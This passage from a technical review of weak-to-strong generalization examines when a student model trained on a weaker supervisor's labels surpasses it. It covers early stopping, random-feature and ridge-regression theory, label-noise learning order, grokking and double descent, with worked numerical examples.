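The researchers prove that, when data are scarce, the outcome at the end of training depends on the quantity $n\,p_b^2\|\nu\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$. Overfitting is benign if this quantity is above one constant and harmful if it is below another, in which case the error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only images. In the simulations, the quantity is about 0.5 with 75 images and 13.5 with 2,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so nobody could have used it to predict the value at which overfitting changes from harmful to benign.

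Memorization helps the student with 2,000 images keep what it has learned. Because it memorizes quickly, it fits wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones, and the mislabelled images stop influencing training before they can dominate. With 20,000 images, the student learns the signals first. This makes it much better early on, but the mislabelled images then continue to push it away from what it has learned. The researchers find it somewhat surprising that training ends at a poor solution when good ones exist and data are abundant.

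They also built a similar problem from the MNIST digits. They dimmed digits 4 through 9 to 2% of normal brightness, replaced a five-pixel border on each image with random noise, and put two digits side by side, either both even or both odd. The models had to classify each pair as even or odd. A pair of bright digits acts as an easy-only image, a pair of dim ones as a hard-only image, and a mixed pair as a both-signal image. The supervisor was a small fully connected network trained on 500 pairs, and the student was a convolutional network trained for 300 epochs. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

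| Weakly labelled pairs | Supervisor | Student | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.4 points |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.8 points |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.7 points |

The gain rises and then falls, which fits a shift from harmful to benign overfitting and then to the regime where long training does damage, but the evidence is weak. The gain at 2,500 pairs is only 1.7 points lower than at 1,000, with a standard error of about 1 if the runs are independent. These accuracies were also measured at the end of training, so they can't show whether the students trained on more data had an early peak.

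The model also makes the supervisor's mistakes unusually harmless. An easy signal always points to the right class, so the supervisor errs only on examples where it has no usable evidence, and its labels for those are nearly random. Systematic errors, such as those of a supervisor misled by word overlap, wouldn't cancel out as these random ones do.

### Learning one component at a time

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler student in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. Both the student and its supervisor are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only how the second layer combines the first layer's outputs. The student's first layer has many more units than the supervisor's. They proved that this difference in size can be enough for the student to surpass its supervisor if training stops early.

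*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time, using the same pair of networks. The networks predict a number, and their error is the average squared difference from the true function, or target. The paper scales the target so that a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. The supervisor has learned the target as well as its limited size allows. The student is infinitely wide, starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and trains on the supervisor's predictions for all possible inputs.

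Without a finite training set, the student has no individual examples to memorize, so any late rise in its error must come from imitating the supervisor.

The student learns in a simple way. Any function of the input is a sum of fixed patterns, or components, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. For each component $i$, the student's features determine a speed $\psi_i$. By time $t$ the student has learned a share

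$$1-e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of whatever the supervisor's predictions contain of that component. At $t = 5$ it has learned 99.3% of a component with $\psi = 1$ but only 4.9% of one with $\psi = 0.01$. The slow component reaches 99.3% at $t = 500$.

In an invented example, the target is a single component with $\psi = 1$. The supervisor reproduces 90% of it and adds a stray component of size 0.3 with $\psi = 0.01$. The supervisor's squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.1$.

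| Training time | Error from the missing part of the target | Error copied from the stray component | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

At $t = 5$, the student's error is less than an eighth of the supervisor's. With unlimited training, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly and its error returns to 0.1.

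In general, Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error into squared bias and variance, defined over many repetitions of the experiment, each with a supervisor that has its own random first layer. The squared bias is the error of the average student, and it falls during training as the student learns the target. The variance measures how much students differ from that average because of accidents in their supervisors' features, and it rises as the students learn those accidents. In the example, the second column is the squared bias and the third is the variance.

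A supervisor with $m$ units can represent roughly the $m$ components with the highest speeds. Most of its stray error lies near the edge of that range, where $\psi$ is small, so the student learns the errors slowly. If the target is well inside the range, the student learns it long before it learns the errors. This ordering arises because the target is simple relative to what the supervisor can represent, and it occurs without any latent knowledge or initial preference for the truth in the student.

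As an example, Oliveira and Paquette place the inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and use ReLU units. The components are then spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on the sphere, and those of higher degree are more complicated. The time to learn a pattern of degree $k$ is roughly $d^{k+1}$, so in 100 dimensions a pattern of degree 4 takes about 10,000 times as long as one of degree 2.

If the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has $d^5$ units, the supervisor's error is about $d^{-3}$. A student that stops when it has learned the degree-2 patterns has an error of about $d^{-6}$. If it continues until it has learned degree 4, its error is about $d^{-5}$, and by degree 6 it is back at the supervisor's $d^{-3}$. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

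### How much better the student can get

The best of those errors, $d^{-6}$, is the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette prove that their formulas never allow anything lower, whatever the target and whenever training stops:

$$\text{student error} \ge (\text{supervisor error})^2$$

In the example, the supervisor's predictions contain only 90% of the target, and the student can't learn more of it than they do. The student therefore misses at least 0.1 of the target, which adds at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to its error.

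The limit matters most when the supervisor is poor. Perfect timing could at best halve a supervisor's error of 0.5, while an error of 0.01 leaves room for a hundredfold improvement.

Medvedev and colleagues had already proved nearly the same limit, but with three quarters of the square instead of the square. Their results apply to actual random networks, whereas the newer formulas describe an idealized average. The newer formulas apply to ReLU networks only if the random features behave, for this purpose, like Gaussian variables with the same correlations. Oliveira and Paquette assume this without proving it, but their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

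The stronger assumption gives a more precise account of how much a student can gain. For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues guarantee that the student's error shrinks roughly as the supervisor's error to the power 1.5. The newer formulas raise this exponent to 2 for targets of a single degree, and they predict an improvement for much smaller supervisors.

### When no stopping time is good enough

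In the example with one target component, the best time to stop is about $t = 7.5$, when the student's error is 0.0106. Suppose the target also has a second, smaller component, with a squared size of 0.02 and a speed of $\psi = 0.01$, which the supervisor reproduces perfectly. At $t = 7.5$ the student has learned only 7% of this component. If training continues, the student learns it at the same speed as it copies the stray component. The best compromise is to stop at about $t = 20$, when the error is 0.026, two and a half times what it would be if the student could learn the new component without copying the stray one.

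Oliveira and Paquette call such stopping times incompatible. In their version, the supervisor has $d^5$ units and the target is mostly of degree 2, with a degree-4 part whose squared size is about $d^{-5}$. Either part alone would allow the full quadratic improvement, which for the degree-2 part is from $d^{-3}$ to $d^{-6}$. If the student stops before it has learned the degree-4 part, its error is about $d^{-5}$ because that part is missing. Training long enough to learn it also leaves an error of about $d^{-5}$, because by then the student has copied the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the degree-2 part.

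The best student is still far better than its supervisor. If the supervisor can represent every component of the target, training doesn't have to stop at exactly the right time. Stopping at any point after the student has learned the target's most complicated component, but before it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity, gives the student an advantage that grows with $d$. This is encouraging because practical stopping rules rarely stop at the best point.

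The other, more serious negative result concerns a supervisor with only $d^3$ units, which is too few to represent degree 4, and a target whose degree-4 part has a squared size proportional to $1/d$. The supervisor misses nearly all of that part, so its error is about $1/d$. The student's error is also at least of order $1/d$ no matter when training stops, so it can improve on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. Stopping early can remove errors that the supervisor added to its predictions, but it can't recover the part of the target that the supervisor missed.

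Oliveira and Paquette disclose that they used language models to generate the examples and the last three appendices, which include the proofs of both negative results. Readers may want the details confirmed independently, but the orders of magnitude follow from the paper's general error formula.

A student can learn a signal that its supervisor can't use only if the supervisor's labels are correlated with that signal. This condition reconciles the second result with *From Linear to Nonlinear*, where the student does learn such signals. The supervisor there can't use a dog's tail, but it correctly labels pictures that contain one because they also contain a face, so its labels carry information about tails. In the random-feature example, the degree-4 part doesn't occur together with anything the supervisor can use, so the supervisor's predictions contain almost no trace of it.

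### Penalties instead of stopping

Stopping early is an indirect way of keeping the student from fitting the weak labels too closely. A more direct way is ridge regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights and lets training finish. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and unlimited data, the student ends up with a share

$$\frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i+\lambda}$$

of each component in the supervisor's predictions. Setting $\lambda = 1/t$ makes this roughly comparable to stopping at time $t$. For $t = 5$, the penalty is 0.2, and the student keeps 4.8% of a component with $\psi = 0.01$, almost the same as with early stopping. But it keeps only 83% of a component with $\psi = 1$, compared with 99.3%. The penalty separates fast and slow components less cleanly, so in the example with one target component, the best penalty gives an error of 0.021, twice that of the best stopping time.

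The errors a penalty can correct depend on whether some components are learned faster than others. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies linear regression with inputs that vary equally in every direction, so all components have the same $\psi$. The supervisor learns from true values with added noise, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on fresh inputs. Each has its own ridge penalty.

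They prove that the student can surpass the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value, which is the noise variance times the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. A supervisor with too weak a penalty has fitted some of the noise, and the student's penalty corrects for it. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best value is 0.25.

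The student's number of examples also matters. If the student has more examples than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty lets it improve on an underpenalized supervisor. If it has fewer, the penalty has to lie within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

This explains why the student in a random-feature network can surpass a perfectly trained supervisor but an ordinary ridge student can't. If a student learns the truth and the errors at the same speed, neither a penalty nor early stopping can separate them. The penalty shrinks both equally, so it can only correct predictions that were too large overall.

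Moniri and Hassani then weaken the student's penalty along one direction, which represents something it learned in pretraining. This gives that direction a higher $\psi$. In their simulations, the student surpassed an optimally penalized supervisor for some penalties when the direction was correlated strongly enough with the truth, but never when the correlation was weak. Pretraining can therefore create the difference in speed that a student needs to surpass such a supervisor, but pretraining on the wrong things would not help.

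Penalties can also help when the networks are nonlinear. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reports that, with ridge penalties on both random-feature networks, training on the supervisor's labels can make error fall faster as the models and data grow.

### A student that starts with knowledge

A model can represent pretraining by having the student learn the truth faster. The latent-knowledge account is the stronger claim that the student already has the answer before it sees any weak labels.

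The random-feature equation can include this with a small change. If the student starts with an amount $s_i$ of component $i$, and the supervisor's predictions contain $f_i$, then at time $t$ the student has

$$e^{-\psi_i t}\,s_i+\left(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\right)f_i$$

If the student starts out fully knowing a component of the target with $\psi = 0.01$ that the supervisor lacks, it still has 95.1% of that component at $t = 5$ but only 0.7% at $t = 500$. Brief training could therefore teach the student the fast components while it keeps slow ones that the supervisor could never have taught. Such a student isn't bound by the supervisor's capacity or by the square of the supervisor's error, and the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved doesn't cover students fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

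The same equation shows that latent knowledge alone doesn't make accuracy rise. A student that already knew every component would start with no error and could only get worse. A student's accuracy can rise before it falls only if the supervisor has something useful to teach that the student can learn quickly. On a language task, that might be which question the trainers want answered.

Moniri and Hassani prove part of this for a small nonlinear network. Their target is the sum of an easy function of one direction in the input and a hard function of another. They compare it to conversing in an unfamiliar language, where the grammar and vocabulary are fairly easy to learn but specific to that language, and reasoning is hard to learn but useful everywhere. One step of training on true labels aligns the supervisor's weights with the easy direction but not the hard one. Pretraining has already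 aligned the student's weights with the hard direction, and after one step on the supervisor's labels they are aligned with both.

The researchers note that too much training on those labels could make the student forget the hard direction. But the theorem covers only one step, and it is about the alignment of the weights, not the accuracy of the answers. As in the equation with a knowledgeable student, the late loss here would include forgetting as well as imitation.

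Even this pretrained student has learned only one direction, which the researchers put there by hand. A language model learns many related abilities from text, possibly including the ability to predict its supervisor's mistakes. In a random-feature network, the stray component would then have a high $\psi$, and the student would copy it early. Real fine-tuning also changes the model's features, so the speeds can change during training, whereas the random-feature equation keeps them fixed. One could still estimate the initial speeds for a pretrained language model by measuring how strongly its first few updates move its answers to new questions towards the truth and towards the supervisor's errors. If the answers moved faster towards the errors, there would be little reason to expect an early peak.

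## Cases in which wrong labels are learned first

Early stopping and the confidence loss both assume that a model learns the correct labels before the errors. That assumption fails in several experiments outside weak-to-strong training. Some networks fit wrong labels or misleading rules first, while others reach their best accuracy so late that early stopping would end training before then.

### Wrong answers in modular arithmetic

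In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They put half of the 12,769 possible sums in the training set and replaced a fixed share of those answers with random wrong ones. Training usually ran for 200,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set.

In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW and Muon, both in networks too small to fit every label and in larger ones. Wider networks memorized faster, and the wrong labels had the biggest lead when there were few of them.

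To explain this, Liu and Lu compare how quickly one update reduces the loss in each group. Let $G_c$ be the sum of the gradients from the $N_c$ correct labels, and $G_n$ the sum from the $N_n$ wrong ones. The loss per example falls at rates proportional to

$$s_c=\frac{\|G_c\|^2+G_c\cdot G_n}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{\|G_n\|^2+G_c\cdot G_n}{N_n}$$

At the start of training, $G_c\cdot G_n$ was negative, so the two groups pulled partly against each other. Both rates were still positive, and $s_n$ was larger. Liu and Lu think $s_n$ was larger because there were few wrong labels, which gave each one a stronger push.

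Group size alone can't cause wrong labels to be learned first. Suppose that 90 correct and 10 wrong labels each have a gradient of length 1, orthogonal to the others in its group, and that the dot product of the two groups' summed gradients, $G_c\cdot G_n$, is −2. The average rate is then 88/90 ≈ 0.98 for the correct labels and 8/10 = 0.8 for the wrong ones. The conflict subtracts 2 from each group's total, which slows the wrong labels more because there are fewer of them. They can be learned faster than the correct labels only if their gradients are longer or reinforce one another more.

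The structure of modular addition may explain why the network learns wrong labels first. The sums that start with 5 all have different correct answers, so associating 5 with the answer 17 helps the network fit at most one correct label. But if one of these sums has the wrong label 17, it may share that label with the sum whose correct answer is 17. When a share $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong, a wrong label matches on average about 0.5 other training labels among sums with the same first number, while a correct label matches only $0.5\alpha$. At 30% noise, the averages are 0.5 and 0.15. The difference shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, which fits the larger lead that wrong labels have at low noise. This conjecture would be easy to test by checking whether the wrong labels that the network fits first are the ones with a match.

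### Whether this contradicts the usual order

Liu and Lu also trained a three-layer network on MNIST with full batches, and report that it too favoured the wrong labels in the first epoch. The last column of the table, calculated to help interpret their figures, assumes that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other digits. A network that recognizes a share $a$ of the digits and has memorized nothing will then match $(1-a)/9$ of the wrong labels by chance.

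| Epoch | Labels corrupted | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Wrong labels matched by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The network matched almost exactly as many wrong labels as it would have by chance. It seems to have matched wrong labels more often than correct ones at epoch 1 only because it was identifying the digits at a rate worse than chance. The figures are also nearly the same at both noise rates, as we would expect if they mostly reflected the network's random starting weights. So the MNIST result is poor evidence that networks fit wrong labels first, and the usual order had already appeared by the second update.

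The number of updates in an epoch may help explain why other studies find the usual order. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with Adam and batches of 512 images, so each epoch contained about 98 updates. A study that measures accuracy once per epoch of that length would miss anything that happens in the first few updates. The choice of optimizer doesn't explain the different results, since Baygorrea and Gomes also used Adam.

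The metrics differ too. Baygorrea and Gomes compared true and wrong labels on the same corrupted images. Liu and Lu compared the fit to wrong labels on corrupted examples with the fit to correct labels on other examples. A network could fit both of Liu and Lu's groups by memorizing them, in which case their comparison would show only which group it memorized faster.

In the arithmetic experiments, the networks probably memorized the wrong answers along with the correct ones before they learned the true rule. They reached 100% training accuracy quickly but improved on new sums only much later. This doesn't show that a network learns a rule for making errors before it learns the true rule, because the errors were random and had no rule to learn.

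Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and updates that fit those in one batch don't help fit those in the next. Consistent with this, *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients from corrupted labels were more dispersed than those from clean labels for much of training. This should make it harder for wrong labels to reinforce one another.

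Language models are therefore unlikely to learn wrong labels first in ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI's student language models trained on batches of 32, and pretraining had usually given them some grasp of the task. A student without that grasp might have to memorize correct and wrong labels alike. But the language models in *Reason to Rote*, which learned ordinary addition from partly wrong answers, still gave the right answers first.

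### When a misleading feature is easier than the task

Biased image datasets are a more worrying case. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues gave each MNIST digit its own colour in 99% of its training images. A network trained on these images had an accuracy of 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data.

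When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was misleading, accuracy barely fell, from 100% to 99.97%. The same asymmetry appeared on CIFAR-10 images with added distortions such as noise or blur. A network trained to name the object relied on the distortion, and its accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 22.7%, while one trained to name the distortion lost about one percentage point. A correlated feature greatly reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the intended one.

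The gradients of a linear classifier again show why. Suppose there are 100 images in two classes, the colour matches the class in 99 of them, and the colour signal is three times as large as the digit signal. At first, colour's influence on the predictions grows at a rate of (99 − 1) × ½ × 3² = 441 and the digit's at 100 × ½ × 1² = 50, so the classifier learns colour almost nine times as fast. Once colour lets the classifier give the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the 99 matching images, the error on each has fallen from ½ to 0.01, and together they contribute only about 1 to the digit's rate. The image whose colour doesn't match contributes about 1 more, so the digit's rate has dropped from 50 to about 2, and half of it comes from that one image.

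Training loss on images with matching colours quickly fell to near zero. Loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the matching images. If training stops while the loss on the exceptions is high, the network will use the colour rule. Validating on more images with the same bias wouldn't reveal the problem, because a network that uses only colour would score 99%.

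Longer training helps here because the exceptions have correct labels. The accuracy on test images with misleading colours shows that the amount it helps depends on the number of exceptions.

| Training images with matching colour | Plain training | Nam and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.2% | 85.8% |
| 98% | 58.1% | 80.7% |
| 99% | 44.8% | 74.2% |
| 99.5% | 28.2% | 63.5% |

Their method uses the early bias to find the exceptions. It trains one network with a loss that favours easy examples, which makes it rely on colour even more. At the same time, it trains a second network and weights each example by

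$$W=\frac{\text{loss of biased network}}{\text{loss of biased network}+\text{loss of second network}}$$

If the biased network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the second network gives it 0.7, the image's weight is 0.03. For an image that the colour rule gets wrong, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.5, which makes the weight 0.81. The second network therefore learns mostly from such exceptions.

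The method of Nam and colleagues does nearly the opposite of early-learning regularization and the auxiliary confidence loss, which both reinforce a model's early predictions. Either of those would strengthen the colour rule. But the method works only if the labels that contradict the easy rule are correct. With random label noise, many apparent exceptions to the rule would be mislabelled examples, and the method would give them extra weight.

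Weak supervision can be worse than these biased datasets. A supervisor that always answered by colour would label the exceptions by colour too, so nothing in the training data would favour answering by digit. The student would keep the error whether training stopped early or continued. If the supervisor labelled some of the exceptions correctly, further training could help, and stopping early would prevent that.

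Later work suggests that early and late learning are often less clearly separated. *Complexity Matters* (2024) points out that many methods for correcting bias start with an early-stopped model, assuming it has learned the misleading feature and little else. The paper found that this assumption holds when the misleading feature is trivial compared with the true one. When the misleading feature was harder or data were limited, the two phases could remain indistinct throughout training.

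This reversal can occur when the supervisor's errors follow a cue that the student finds easier to use than the true concept, and a supervised language model could easily meet that condition. OpenAI's students imitated errors on long prompts early in training for a similar reason. Pretraining could help or hurt, because it can make the true concept easy to use but can also make cues such as a confident tone easy to use. The outcome depends on which is easier for the particular student, so results from small image networks can't settle how often this happens in language models.

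### Memorizing first and generalizing later

A network can also fit its whole training set long before it does well on new examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalization its name in *Grokking*. On small arithmetic datasets, some of their networks went from chance-level to perfect accuracy on new problems long after overfitting the training data. Stopping training when validation accuracy showed no sign of improving would have prevented this later gain.

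Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of all sums modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced at random. They varied the weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights throughout training.

| Weight decay | Wrong training labels fitted by the end | Accuracy on new sums by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |
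| 5 | Some | Nearly 100% |
| 15 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | Almost none | Chance level |

Without weight decay, the network memorized the wrong answers and still learned modular addition. Only some of its units had weights that followed a regular wave pattern, which is how these networks represent modular addition. As the researchers removed the least regular units, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but remained accurate on new sums. When they removed the most regular units instead, it still reproduced the wrong answers but lost the ability to add.

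With suitable weight decay, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and new sums. It then unlearned the wrong answers, and its training accuracy suddenly dropped towards 65%, the share of labels left uncorrupted. This reverses late-error ordering, because the network learned the errors early and lost them later. Longer training isn't always safe even here, since at the highest weight decay the network reached perfect accuracy on new sums before its weights shrank so far that it could no longer do the task.

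Liu and Lu add that a network can learn the rule even when its answers don't show it. They trained a network with 80% wrong labels, then kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights, and the network became almost perfectly accurate on new sums. A similar step in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. But choosing what to keep required knowing how networks represent modular addition, and for most language tasks nobody knows the equivalent of the strongest wave. A more general method, which selected whole units by how strongly they could affect the output, helped much less.

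Changing the wrong labels throughout training can also limit memorization. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a method that adds fresh random label noise during training. At first, learning of the real signal and memorization of noise in the inputs both grow exponentially. Memorization then levels off because the label noise keeps disrupting it, while learning of the signal continues to grow. A weak supervisor's errors don't have this effect, because it gives the same input the same wrong label every time.

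A network learns wrong labels first when it can memorize examples faster than it can find a compact rule that explains them. It then needs many passes through the data to find the rule, and usually some pressure towards small weights to discard the errors completely. A pretrained student probably won't meet these conditions in one or two passes, but it could come closer if it trains for hundreds of epochs on a small training set for a new formal task.

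Even then, weight decay wouldn't necessarily remove a supervisor's errors. It removed the random ones because no compact rule could reproduce them, but a compact rule can reproduce systematic errors, and weight decay might favour that rule as much as the true one. That may be why stronger weight penalties didn't significantly help OpenAI's students.

### When test error falls a second time

In other experiments, networks learn the correct labels first, as usual, but early stopping still ends training at the wrong time. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs on data with random label noise. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, then fell again. In medium-sized networks it fell and then rose, and in small ones it only fell. On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, a large network's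 final test error could be lower than its early minimum.

One explanation is that networks learn some useful features slowly. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) presents a linear model in which label noise affects only the features that the model learns quickly. The error rises as the model fits this noise, then falls as it learns the slower, cleaner features. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) gives a related account, in which the total error is the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their minima at different times.

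The learning-speed equation from the random-feature model gives a simplified version in which the target has a fast component ($\psi$ = 1) with squared size 0.7 and a slow one ($\psi$ = 0.01) with squared size 0.2. The labels contain both components in full, plus an error learned at an intermediate speed ($\psi$ = 0.1). The table gives the student's total error for three sizes of label error.

| Squared size of label error | Student's error at $t$ = 3 | At $t$ = 17 | With unlimited training |
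|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.191 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.309 | 0.250 |

With the smallest label error, the student improves throughout training. With the medium label error, it gets worse for a while but ends up much better than at its early best. With the largest, it gets worse and then recovers only partly, so stopping early gives the best result.

Stephenson and Lee found roughly this pattern in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Test error fell a second time only in wider networks and with more than about 2.5% label noise. At the higher noise levels they tested, up to 10%, the later minimum was no lower than the early one. This disagrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' result at 10% noise, perhaps because Stephenson and Lee trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports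 that the later peak in accuracy can be higher than the early one at about 5% noise, and recommends waiting longer before stopping when there is little noise.

That range may exclude many practical cases. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and weak supervisors often make more mistakes than that. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* found that stopping at the error minimum was critical for an image network trained with 20% noise, even though the error later fell again.

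Kubo and colleagues found that the later improvement can take thousands of epochs to begin. With 30% label noise, their largest network learned only the clean labels for about 100 epochs and then fitted the noisy ones. Its test loss began to fall again around epoch 7,000, after nearly 700,000 updates. Two smaller networks fitted their labels about as well but showed no such improvement in a million epochs.

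As the networks fitted the wrong labels, their internal activations for correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class grew apart, especially in the later layers. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images produced activations similar to those of the clean training images and unlike those of the mislabelled ones. These networks could therefore reproduce a wrong label on a training image without applying it to new images. This separation wasn't sufficient for recovery, though, since the medium-sized network had it too and did not recover.

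A systematic error would be harder to isolate. New questions that share the misleading cue would presumably produce activations like those of the mislabelled training examples, so the student would give them the same wrong answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise need not be truly random to produce a second fall in error, as long as the network can't learn the rule behind it. The student might be unable to learn the rule behind a weak model's more obscure mistakes, but it could learn a simple habit such as answering "yes" when wording overlaps.

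The evidence from language models also gives little reason to expect a late recovery. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation transformers without adding label noise, test loss rose and fell again with larger models but not with longer training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because common training practices such as early stopping prevent it. None of this work fine-tuned a pretrained model on a weaker model's labels for thousands of epochs, so a late recovery remains possible, but a student that stops after one or two epochs would never reach it.
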